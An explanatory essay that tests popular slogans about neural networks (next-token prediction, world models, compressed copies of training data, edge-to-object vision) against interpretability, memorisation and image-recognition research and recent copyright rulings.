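Even a model that has had only pretraining need not work by word statistics just because it was trained to predict words. The blogger Scott Alexander argues this in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) by comparing training with evolution. Evolution shaped the human brain by favouring whatever helped people survive and reproduce, but a person doing a sum is thinking about numbers, and talking about reproduction would not explain their method. Similarly, gradient descent keeps whatever changes to the weights improve prediction, but the resulting procedure need not contain anything like a list of which words follow which.

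Alexander concedes that the comparison mixes levels. Evolution corresponds better to the companies that design AI, and next-token prediction to the way a brain, according to one theory in neuroscience, learns by predicting its next sensory input. The comparison still shows that the inference is bad, but it can't show what the procedure is. Alexander's further suggestion that a model's insides probably look like a human world-model needs separate evidence.

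Suppose one model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so the slogan doesn't explain why the first is good on 1970s pitchers and hopeless on whisking eggs. Grzankowski and colleagues, who give this example, also ask why people who want to be hard-nosed say that a model only predicts tokens, when they could say that it only multiplies numbers. The usual reason is that the model was trained specifically to predict tokens, not just to multiply numbers, but then its later training on answering questions should count too.

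### Tracing one answer

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out what procedure it uses. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Their main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between one prompt and one output.

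Individual units in a network are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network to imitate many of the model's layers using 30 million features, which are patterns of activation. Only a few features are active at a time, and the researchers label each one by looking at the texts that activate it. The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt they add correction terms, which nobody can interpret, to make the second network's activations match the original's. They also copy where the original model's attention went, without explaining why. Then they calculate how strongly each active feature increases or decreases the activation of others, delete the weak links and group similar features by hand.

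In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes an imitation of the model, the researchers tested it by intervening on the original. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result would be hard to explain if the model had merely stored "Austin" as the word that follows this sentence.

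Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes from that quarter, and they say even these graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism. So the graphs can show that a model sometimes uses a certain procedure, but not how often.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known of these cases concerns planning. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had begun the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise, choosing words one at a time and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

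When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the wording that led up to it. When they suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", the model became much more likely to end the line with "green". The same change at any other position had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with the injected word 70% of the time, usually in a sentence that made sense.

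A language model can keep a plan even though it produces one token at a time. Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so whatever the model computed at the line break stays the same as the line grows, and attention can retrieve information from it at every later token.

A high success rate for injected words shows that the model can follow a plan, but not that it usually makes one. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They also studied one model whose weights are not public, so nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment on it.

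Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) later tested 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, in *What's the Plan?*, using a much simpler method. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations on first lines ending in each sound, then added the difference between the two averages to its activations at the last word of a new first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original one.

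Maar and colleagues also tested whether this steering affects the words leading up to the rhyme, since it might only change the model's record of the first line's sound, which the model then looks up when a rhyme is due. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. It picked one with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line had been leading towards that rhyme. They also steered answers to questions, for instance from a noun that takes "an" to one that takes "a". In all 23 models the article tended to change as well, although it comes before the noun.

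The results vary with the model. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in two of the larger models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first reported replicating Anthropic's result in two small models, but a correction in July 2026 withdrew part of that claim. Changing the activations at the line break had no effect in these models. The intervention worked only at the last token before the rhyming word, where a model that was improvising would also choose the word. Small models may therefore prepare for a rhyme less thoroughly than large ones. The word "plan" covers a range of mechanisms, and in all of these experiments it means only that information about a later word influences the words before it.

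### Counting to the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that is plainly prediction, whereas the rhyme result can make it seem that the model is doing something else. Some documents break every line at a fixed width, and a line break is a token like any other. To predict it, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are and whether the next word will fit. Its input doesn't include the number of characters, because it receives tokens, which vary in length.

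Gurnee and colleagues found that the model adds up the lengths of the tokens and stores the running count as a position on a curve. Alexander explains that a separate feature for every possible count would require 100 features for a line of 100 characters, while a single number that rose with the count would need more precision than the network has. The curve, which winds through about six dimensions, is a compromise between the two. Attention then in effect rotates one such curve against another, which lets the model compare the count with the line's width. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* looked for the same ability in open models and found that size alone does not determine which have it.

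Lindsey and colleagues found arithmetic in another unlikely place, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When Haiku predicted the citation's year, a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active. The volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 is from 1995. When the researchers replaced the active feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

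Nobody could have worked out either method from the fact that the model predicts tokens. That fact explains why learning to count was useful, but evidence from inside the model is needed to show how it counts.

The claim that such a system cannot produce anything new has held up worst. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The slogan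 gives no reason to expect such a proof. It doesn't strictly rule one out, since a good enough predictor of mathematical writing would have to do mathematics, but it is equally compatible with a model that cannot add.

### What the objective does predict

"It predicts the next word" is easiest to defend without the "only", as a way to forecast a model's mistakes from its training objective. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach. It argues that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is itself a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant.

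One test used a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". A program that reverses the shift decodes likely and unlikely sentences equally well. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got 51% right when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

Probability theory shows how this could happen. When a system is unsure of its decoding, it can combine the evidence from the cipher with how common each candidate answer is:

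odds after decoding = odds from the cipher × odds from how common the answers are

Suppose the evidence from the cipher favours the correct sentence over a wrong one by 10 to 1, but the wrong sentence is 20 times more common in ordinary text. The combined odds are then 2 to 1 in favour of the wrong sentence. Choosing the sentence with the better odds is sensible when the evidence is uncertain, but it produces fluent mistakes. A system that decoded perfectly would have no uncertainty, so it would not matter how common the answer was.

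In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on o1, an early "reasoning" model that OpenAI had trained to write out long workings before answering. It did far better overall, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks, but its accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was. On the cipher, it ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. So further training had weakened the effect of the original objective but not removed it.

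GPT-4 and o1 are now old, and their scores don't show what models can do in late 2026. The method is still a good example of an explanation at what Marr called the computational level. McCoy and colleagues predicted a specific weakness before testing for it, and the tests could have proved them wrong. Teachers can give students something useful by telling them that a chatbot's mistakes tend to look like ordinary sentences, rather than that it only predicts words and so cannot solve a new problem.

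### "It has a model of the world"

People who reject the slogan often claim instead that a language model has learned a model of the world. The standard evidence comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, written as lists of squares. They gave it neither the board nor the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

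The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. The best probes misread 1.7% of squares, compared with about a quarter for the same probes on a network with random weights, so the information came largely from training. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers altered the activations so that the probe would read a different board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could reach that board. This meets the three requirements that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from Harding, because the activation pattern carries the information, the network uses it, and the pattern can be made to misrepresent the board.

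This result shows that learning to predict sequences can produce an internal representation of what the sequences describe. It is much weaker evidence about chatbots, because an Othello board has 64 squares and a few exact rules, and training can cover the game far more thoroughly than any collection of text covers the world.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, showed how far good prediction can get without the underlying law. They trained a network on the paths of planets around simulated stars, and it learned to predict new orbits very accurately. Newton's law explains such orbits by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

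*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

If the network's predictions had been based on this law, a little further training should have been enough for it to output the force correctly. Vafa and colleagues gave it that training and then searched for the formula that best fitted its outputs. They got a complicated formula with no physical meaning, and a different one when they used another sample of solar systems.

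They applied the same approach to Othello. After further training to reconstruct the board, a network often produced boards that had pieces in the wrong places but allowed the same legal next moves as the real board. It had kept the distinctions that mattered for predicting the next move and often got the others wrong. This is consistent with Li and colleagues, who showed that information about the board was present and in use. But finding such information in a network doesn't guarantee that the network will use it in a new task.

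The orbit experiment has limits too. Planets follow regular ellipses, so a network can predict their motion without representing a force, as Kepler did before Newton. Such a network does have a model of orbits, and would go wrong only when asked about something else. Like the slogan it replaces, "It has a model of the world" is therefore too vague unless we specify which things the network models and which tasks the model is good enough for.

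A more accurate short account is that a chatbot writes one word at a time, using procedures that training kept because they helped it predict text and, later, earn high scores. Some of these procedures look ahead, count or combine facts, and others rely on what people usually write. Readers can't tell from this account which kind produced a given answer, and for most answers nobody has checked.

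## "It stores a compressed copy of its training data"

A language model must retain something from the text it learned from to predict new text. Two popular explanations disagree about what it retains. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gave one in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), which compares the model to an image file that saves space by discarding detail. Chiang imagines someone who is about to lose the internet forever and has a server with room for only 1% of the web's text. A program could store statistical regularities instead of the words, then answer questions with the gist. Exact quotations would be lost, but readers wouldn't notice the missing detail because the answers would be in fluent sentences.

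Chiang explains a chatbot's invented facts the same way, comparing them to the errors of a Xerox photocopier. In 2013 a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house whose rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. In the copy, all three rooms were labelled 14.13, because the machine had saved space by storing one image for patches that looked alike. The wrong numbers were legible, so nobody could spot them without the original.

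AI companies have told regulators that their models do not store training data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's 2023 statement to the US Copyright Office that "the models do not store copies of the information that they learn ...". PetaPixel's *Here's Why AI Companies Think They Can Use Photographers' Work Without Compensation* (2023) quotes a similar statement from Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion: "Models learn behaviors, they do not store works".

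Researchers who have measured what models retain find that it varies greatly from one text to another, but each explanation gives a single answer for all of the training data.

### How prediction compresses text

Chiang's comparison has an exact mathematical basis. Suppose two people have the same language model, and one wants to send the other a text. Before each token, both can compute the same probabilities for what comes next, so the sender only has to transmit enough information to pick out the right token. With a method called arithmetic coding, a token with probability *p* costs about

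−log₂ *p* bits

A token with probability 1/8 therefore takes 3 bits, because three yes/no answers single out one of eight equally likely options. If the four tokens of a short sentence have probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/64, the sentence takes 1 + 3 + 2 + 6 = 12 bits. Without a model, each token from a vocabulary of 2,048 would take 11 bits, so the sentence would take 44.

Pretraining minimises this same quantity, so every improvement in a model's predictions shortens the compressed version of its training text.

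But those 12 bits are in the message, not in the model, so the receiver can't recover the sentence from the weights alone. A good model also compresses texts it was never trained on, so compressing a text well doesn't prove that the model stored it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly adds two numbers whose sum wasn't in its training data.

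Chiang's essay contains a similar example, which people who repeat the JPEG line usually leave out. The best way to compress a file of a million sums is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program. The program would reproduce every sum in the file and also get new ones right. Chiang concluded that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had not found those rules, because its accuracy fell to 10% on five-digit numbers. That was fair evidence about GPT-3, but it doesn't apply to the models that now prove theorems.

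kripken draws the general conclusion that compression needs an algorithm, and that calling a network a compressor leaves open which one it uses. A chess program might judge positions just by counting the pieces, with 3 points for a knight and 5 for a rook. This is very lossy compression, since all positions with the same pieces look identical to the program. It is also a rule that works on positions nobody has ever played, which a blurred picture of old games would not provide.

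Chiang proposed dropping the analogy once models could write text good enough to train new models. Developers now train models on such text, and Microsoft's Phi-4 learned largely from text that other models had generated. But a calculator that replaced a file of sums would also pass this test, because its new sums would be as good as the ones in the file. Passing therefore counts against the comparison to a JPEG, but not against the broader claim that models compress their training data.

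### How much fits in the weights

Morris and colleagues use code lengths to separate what a model has memorised from the general patterns it has learned. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs only 30, the trained model has memorised 70 bits about it.

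To measure the most a model can memorise, the researchers trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters (essentially, weights), on random tokens. Random data contain no patterns to learn, so a model can compress them only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information. As the researchers added sequences, the total that a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

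Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that found about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 for its own small networks. The figure depends on the network, the material and the training, but even the highest estimate is tiny compared with a modern training set. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that learned from 15 trillion tokens. Suppose that good compression would reduce that text to 3 bits per token, as if every token had a probability of 1/8:

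| | Calculation | Bits | In novels of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the model | 8 billion × 3.6 | 28.8 billion | 96,000 |
| Compressed training text | 15 trillion × 3 | 45 trillion | 150 million |

Even after compression, the model has room for only about one part in 1,560 (0.06%) of its training text, well below Chiang's figure of 1%, so it can't be storing a copy of the whole.

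The table also shows why this argument, which companies could fairly make, doesn't prove that a model contains no copies. The first Harry Potter novel is slightly over 100,000 tokens long, and the estimated capacity would fit 96,000 books of that length. The real number must be far smaller, because the same weights also have to hold grammar, facts and skills. Nobody has shown, either, that a measurement on small models and random tokens carries over to large models. Even an accurate capacity figure would limit only the total a model can store, and couldn't be used to tell which texts it keeps.

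Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise it until they reach capacity, then rely more on general patterns. When the training set was large and free of duplicates, a model completed passages from it no more often than passages it had never seen. But commercial training sets can include the same famous passage many times, and repetition makes memorisation more likely.

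### Which books a model keeps

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training (*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, 2025). They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters throughout the book.

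The probability of an exact 50-token continuation is normally tiny. Even if the model gave each correct token a probability of 90%, the probability of all 50 would be only 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%. At that threshold, 50 tokens take about 10 bits to encode, compared with 150 bits at 3 bits per token.

They checked their method for false positives by testing it on books published after the models' training had ended. It found only material such as copyright notices and popular quotations. Results were similar for Phi-4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. The passages found there included a quotation from the King James Bible.

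Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. The exceptions were striking, as the share of two novels that each of three models could reproduce with a probability of at least 1% shows:

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

All three models had Books3 in their training data, so a book's presence there doesn't determine whether a model has memorised it. An average would also hide how much memorisation varies between books. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given only the opening words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with the researchers' software supplying chapter headings where the model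 stopped.

That result contradicts OpenAI's general statement about "the models" and Chiang's claim that anyone looking for an exact sequence would only ever get an approximation. A JPEG loses detail across the whole image, whereas this model stored a few books almost exactly and most of the others hardly at all.

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because text that one test misses may still be in the weights. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% when given 800.

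### Commercial models and a disputed figure

Companies add safeguards to stop their commercial products from reciting books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) still recovered between 4% and 96% of the same Harry Potter novel from four such products, though most of their attempts on other books yielded 10% or less.

Liu and colleagues reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. People preparing lawsuits asked A. Feder Cooper, who worked on both of the extraction studies above, whether they could rely on this result. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) advises against it. Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they call a passage memorised. Liu and colleagues counted runs of five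 words, which a fluent writer can match by accident, and their prompts may have revealed some of the wording. Cooper also notes that they did not run the same procedure on books published after training, and that a control they described as showing almost no extraction scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

Cooper also complains that the paper doesn't report how long the matches were, but one version of it does. In the main experiment, 76.6% of the words counted as memorised were in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. But runs of 50 or more words from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, which neither chance nor a helpful prompt could plausibly explain. The long matches are therefore good evidence that these models hold large parts of a few books, though the headline figure is poor evidence about how much of a typical book they hold.

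### Two courts, two answers

In November 2025 courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a model contains copies of works used to train it.

The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos". Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) recounts that GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT returned large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple questions. OpenAI replied that its models reflect statistical patterns and do not store specific texts, according to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*.

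The court largely sided with GEMA. It held that memorised lyrics are a reproduction under copyright law even if they exist only as probabilities spread over many parameters. According to the law firm CMS, it was enough that the model could produce recognisable lyrics. The judges had evidence, much like that of Cooper and colleagues, that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%" (quoted in Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*). OpenAI also relied on an exception that lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. The court accepted that this could cover copies made while preparing the training data, but not the training of the model itself (Meese 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). OpenAI appealed, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional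 Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, whose training data included Getty's photographs. During the trial Getty dropped its copyright claims about the pictures the model produced and about the training, the latter because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Getty kept a narrower claim. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy" of a work, and Getty argued that the model was one because making it had involved copying photographs, whether or not the model still contained any. The High Court accepted that something intangible, like a file of weights, could be an infringing copy. But it held that Stable Diffusion was not one, because an infringing copy has to be a copy and the model's weights had never contained or stored the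 photographs. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

The two courts disagreed less than the headlines suggested. In Munich, the claimants showed the judges the memorised words, and the court had to decide whether storing them in scattered form counts as reproduction. In London, Getty did not argue that the weights stored its photographs, so the court did not have to decide what would follow if they did. Its finding applies to the evidence in that case and not to image generators in general. Researchers had already recovered near-copies of some training images from image generators in 2023. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in *A landmark decision in Munich*, describes the German judgment as the first in Europe to address these questions directly.

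Both kinds of finding are compatible with the measurements, because one model can contain a copy of one work and not of another. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the US Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI training says that weights may in some cases contain copies of training data. Cooper and colleagues point out that this variation between works is awkward for both sides in American lawsuits. A company can't defend itself by saying that models in general only learn patterns. But authors who sue as a group will find it hard to show that they have all suffered the same injury, because a model may have memorised one author's book and almost nothing of another's. Proof of a copy would not be enough to decide an American case, since the law permits some copying as fair use.

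The blurry JPEG is a fairly harmless simplification for someone who only wants to know why a chatbot invents facts. Neither it nor the companies' reply helps someone who wants to know whether a particular book is in a particular model. A short account that would serve both readers is that a language model stores a few texts almost word for word and most hardly at all, and that someone has to test the model to find out which. Lin recommends checking whether each output is a near-verbatim copy of something in the training set. An output that isn't may still borrow from a source, because a model can also paraphrase a text or reproduce the structure of its argument without giving credit, and matching words will not catch that.

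## "It finds edges, then parts, then objects"

Comparing a model to a blurry JPEG leaves out what its layers do with a new input. According to a popular account of networks that recognise images, the first layers find edges, the middle layers combine edges into parts such as wheels or eyes, and the last layers combine the parts into cars or faces.

Researchers have offered the same account. The 2015 review of deep learning by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton says that later layers "detect objects as combinations of these parts". *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) quotes this line and also cites a method that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published in 2014. The method traces a unit's activation back to the pixels that produced it, and for units in the higher layers the resulting pictures often highlighted parts of objects.

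The account conflates what the network's units respond to with what its answer depends on. A network could contain a unit that responds to wheels and still recognise cars mainly by their paintwork.

### Looking for edges in a digit network

Sanderson's (2017) video *But what is a neural network?*, made for the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, introduces beginners to a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so the network has 784 inputs. It has two hidden layers (those between the input and the output) with 16 units each, and ten output units, one for each digit. The network therefore has 784 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 10 = 12,960 weights. Each of the 42 hidden and output units also has a bias, a number added to the weighted sum of its inputs, so there are 13,002 adjustable numbers in total.

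The written version, 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, explains why layers might help. A 9 is a loop above a line, and a loop consists of short edges, so the first hidden layer might find edges and the second might find loops and lines. Suitable weights can detect an edge. For example, a unit could multiply the brightness of three pixels, one above the other, by −1, 2 and −1, and add the results. A thin bright line across the middle pixel (0, 1, 0) gives 2, while an evenly bright patch (1, 1, 1) gives 0. The lesson presents these roles for the layers as a hope and leaves open whether the trained network works this way.

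The network in 3Blue1Brown's videos doesn't find the expected edges. Each unit in its first hidden layer has one weight for every pixel, so the unit's weights can be displayed as a picture. In 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, these pictures show loose blobs that look "almost random". The network still classifies about 96% of new images correctly, but it also confidently identifies an image of random noise as a 5. The check for edges comes 13 minutes into the second video, *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, so anyone who watches only the first will remember the edges and loops.

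### Why a network can do without the parts

Training rewards right answers, however the network reaches them. A network can usually tell a centred 1 from a centred 0 by checking one pixel in the middle of the image for ink, without detecting edges or loops. Telling all ten digits apart takes more evidence, but many weighted sums of pixels can provide it even if none of them matches a pattern that has a name.

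3Blue1Brown also points out that this network's training doesn't use information about which pixels are next to each other. The network could therefore learn equally well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, even though the shuffled images would contain no loops. The network is confident about noise because every training image was a clear digit in the middle of the frame, and the training objective never rewarded uncertainty.

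The digit example uses an old design, and most image networks since the 2010s have been convolutional. A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so it processes neighbouring pixels together and can detect a pattern learned in one corner anywhere else. Edges are much more likely to be useful to such a network, and the digit example can't show that it lacks edge detectors.

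But convolutional networks can also classify many images without using whole objects. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge modified a common one, ResNet-50, so that it could use only small patches of an image, not their arrangement. Geirhos and colleagues report the results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The normal network had the right category among its top five guesses 92.9% of the time. The figure was 86.4% with patches of 33 × 33 pixels and 70% with patches of 9 × 9, each of which covers less than 0.2% of a standard image.

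### A cat with the skin of an elephant

If small patches are nearly enough, a network might rely on texture, such as fur, more than on shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. Using software that repaints one picture in the style of another, they made 1,280 images, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Four networks classified the same images.

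Many of the images were hard to recognise, so the main comparison includes only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Of these, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's. The figures for the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. The researchers then trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. Its share of shape answers rose to 81%. The same design can therefore learn to favour either shape or texture, depending on its training images.

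The claim that networks see texture rather than shape became an influential correction to the standard account, but it has since needed correcting too. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three faults in the test. The elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, which gave texture an advantage. Some of the "textures" contained shapes. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

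Burgert and colleagues instead damaged one clue at a time and measured how much accuracy survived. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of squares and shuffled them. They reduced texture by smoothing fine detail while keeping the edges sharp. Twenty people and twelve networks took the test. The table gives accuracy on the damaged images as a share of accuracy on the originals:

| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
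|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images and text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling the squares should do little harm to a network that relies on fine texture, because each square keeps its texture. But the basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when the squares were small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape (the form of an object's parts) and that better training reduces this dependence.

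The comparison between the columns is not entirely fair. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, smoothing left about half of an image's texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of its shape. Shuffling also creates new edges where the squares meet, which could confuse a network regardless of the missing shape. The result is good evidence that networks don't use only texture, but it can't show whether shape or texture matters more.

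In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the original conflict images. Their agreement about the textures was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues also object to scoring by ratio, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

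Kim and colleagues made new images that show either a shape or a texture alone, and changed the scoring. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, which is almost no preference. This result is partly due to the choice of images, since they picked ten categories for their distinctive shapes and ten for their textures. None of the images put shape and texture in conflict, so the new score doesn't show which one the model would follow if they conflicted.

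The features a network relies on also vary with the kind of images it is trained on. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images, it relied more on colour, and when they trained it on aerial and satellite images, it relied more on texture. A general claim that image networks recognise objects by shape, or by texture, is therefore likely to be wrong for some networks.

### Pictures made for a single unit

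Accuracy tests show which clues affect the answer but reveal little about individual units. Researchers often study units with feature visualisation, in which a computer starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise one unit's activation as far as possible. This uses the same slope calculation as training, but changes the image instead of the weights.

These pictures seem to confirm the standard account. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) note that pictures for lower layers generally show stripes, colours and textures, while those for higher layers tend to show objects or parts of them. They tested whether the pictures help people predict what a network does. Participants saw synthetic pictures for one part of a convolutional network called Inception V1,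 then chose which of two new photographs would strongly activate that part.

Participants were right 82% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the pictures were informative. But when Borowski and colleagues replaced them with ordinary photographs that strongly activated the same part of the network, accuracy rose to 92%, and correct answers came 3.7 seconds faster on average. Experts did no better than beginners. These figures are close to a best case, because one photograph in each pair came from the highest activations and the other from the lowest, and photographs with middling activations would be harder to judge.

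A synthetic picture can also be unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built such a case in *Don't trust your eyes*. They started with one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts, and added a detector that distinguishes photographs from synthetic pictures. The detector switches a new unit between the two, so the new unit responds to feathers in photographs but produces a doughnut under feature visualisation. With similar wiring, the researchers could make units display the *Mona Lisa*. When they manipulated the pictures for the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

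Nobody expects training to produce that wiring by accident, so the researchers also examined an unmodified Inception V1. If a synthetic picture for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. Through the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were only about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of unrelated things are, and the similarity rose only in the last third. The comparison covers pictures made for the network's final units, and a picture made for an edge detector in an early layer might match photographs better.

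Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no method of maximising a unit, however clever, can be guaranteed to work for neural networks in general. A function's maximum reveals very little about the rest of it. Suppose two units each take one number between 0 and 1, and both give 0 for an input of 0 and 1 for an input of 1. The first rises steadily, while the second stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.9. The same input maximises both, but for an input of 0.8 the first gives 0.8 and the second gives 0. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so it is compatible with Borowski and colleagues' finding that the pictures often help. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to come up with explanations and another method to confirm those explanations.

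### Where the account holds up

Researchers have confirmed some parts of the standard account this way. The first layer of a convolutional network works directly on pixels, so researchers can view its weights as small pictures, as in the digit network. They commonly find detectors for colour and for edges at various angles.

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described units a little further into Inception V1 that respond to curves facing in particular directions. Images generated to activate these units showed curves, and so did the photographs that activated them most. When the researchers rotated a curve, one unit's activation fell as the next one's rose. The weights also fitted this explanation, since each unit added up signals from earlier detectors for lines that lay along its curve. The researchers then built a working curve detector by setting the weights by hand according to their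 explanation.

Any one of these checks might have misled the researchers, but it is hard to think of another explanation that would pass them all. The checks cover only a few units fairly early in one network, though. In deeper layers, the evidence is more mixed, partly because some units respond to several unrelated things. Burgert and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which these layers contained shape information that the network did not consistently use to classify images.

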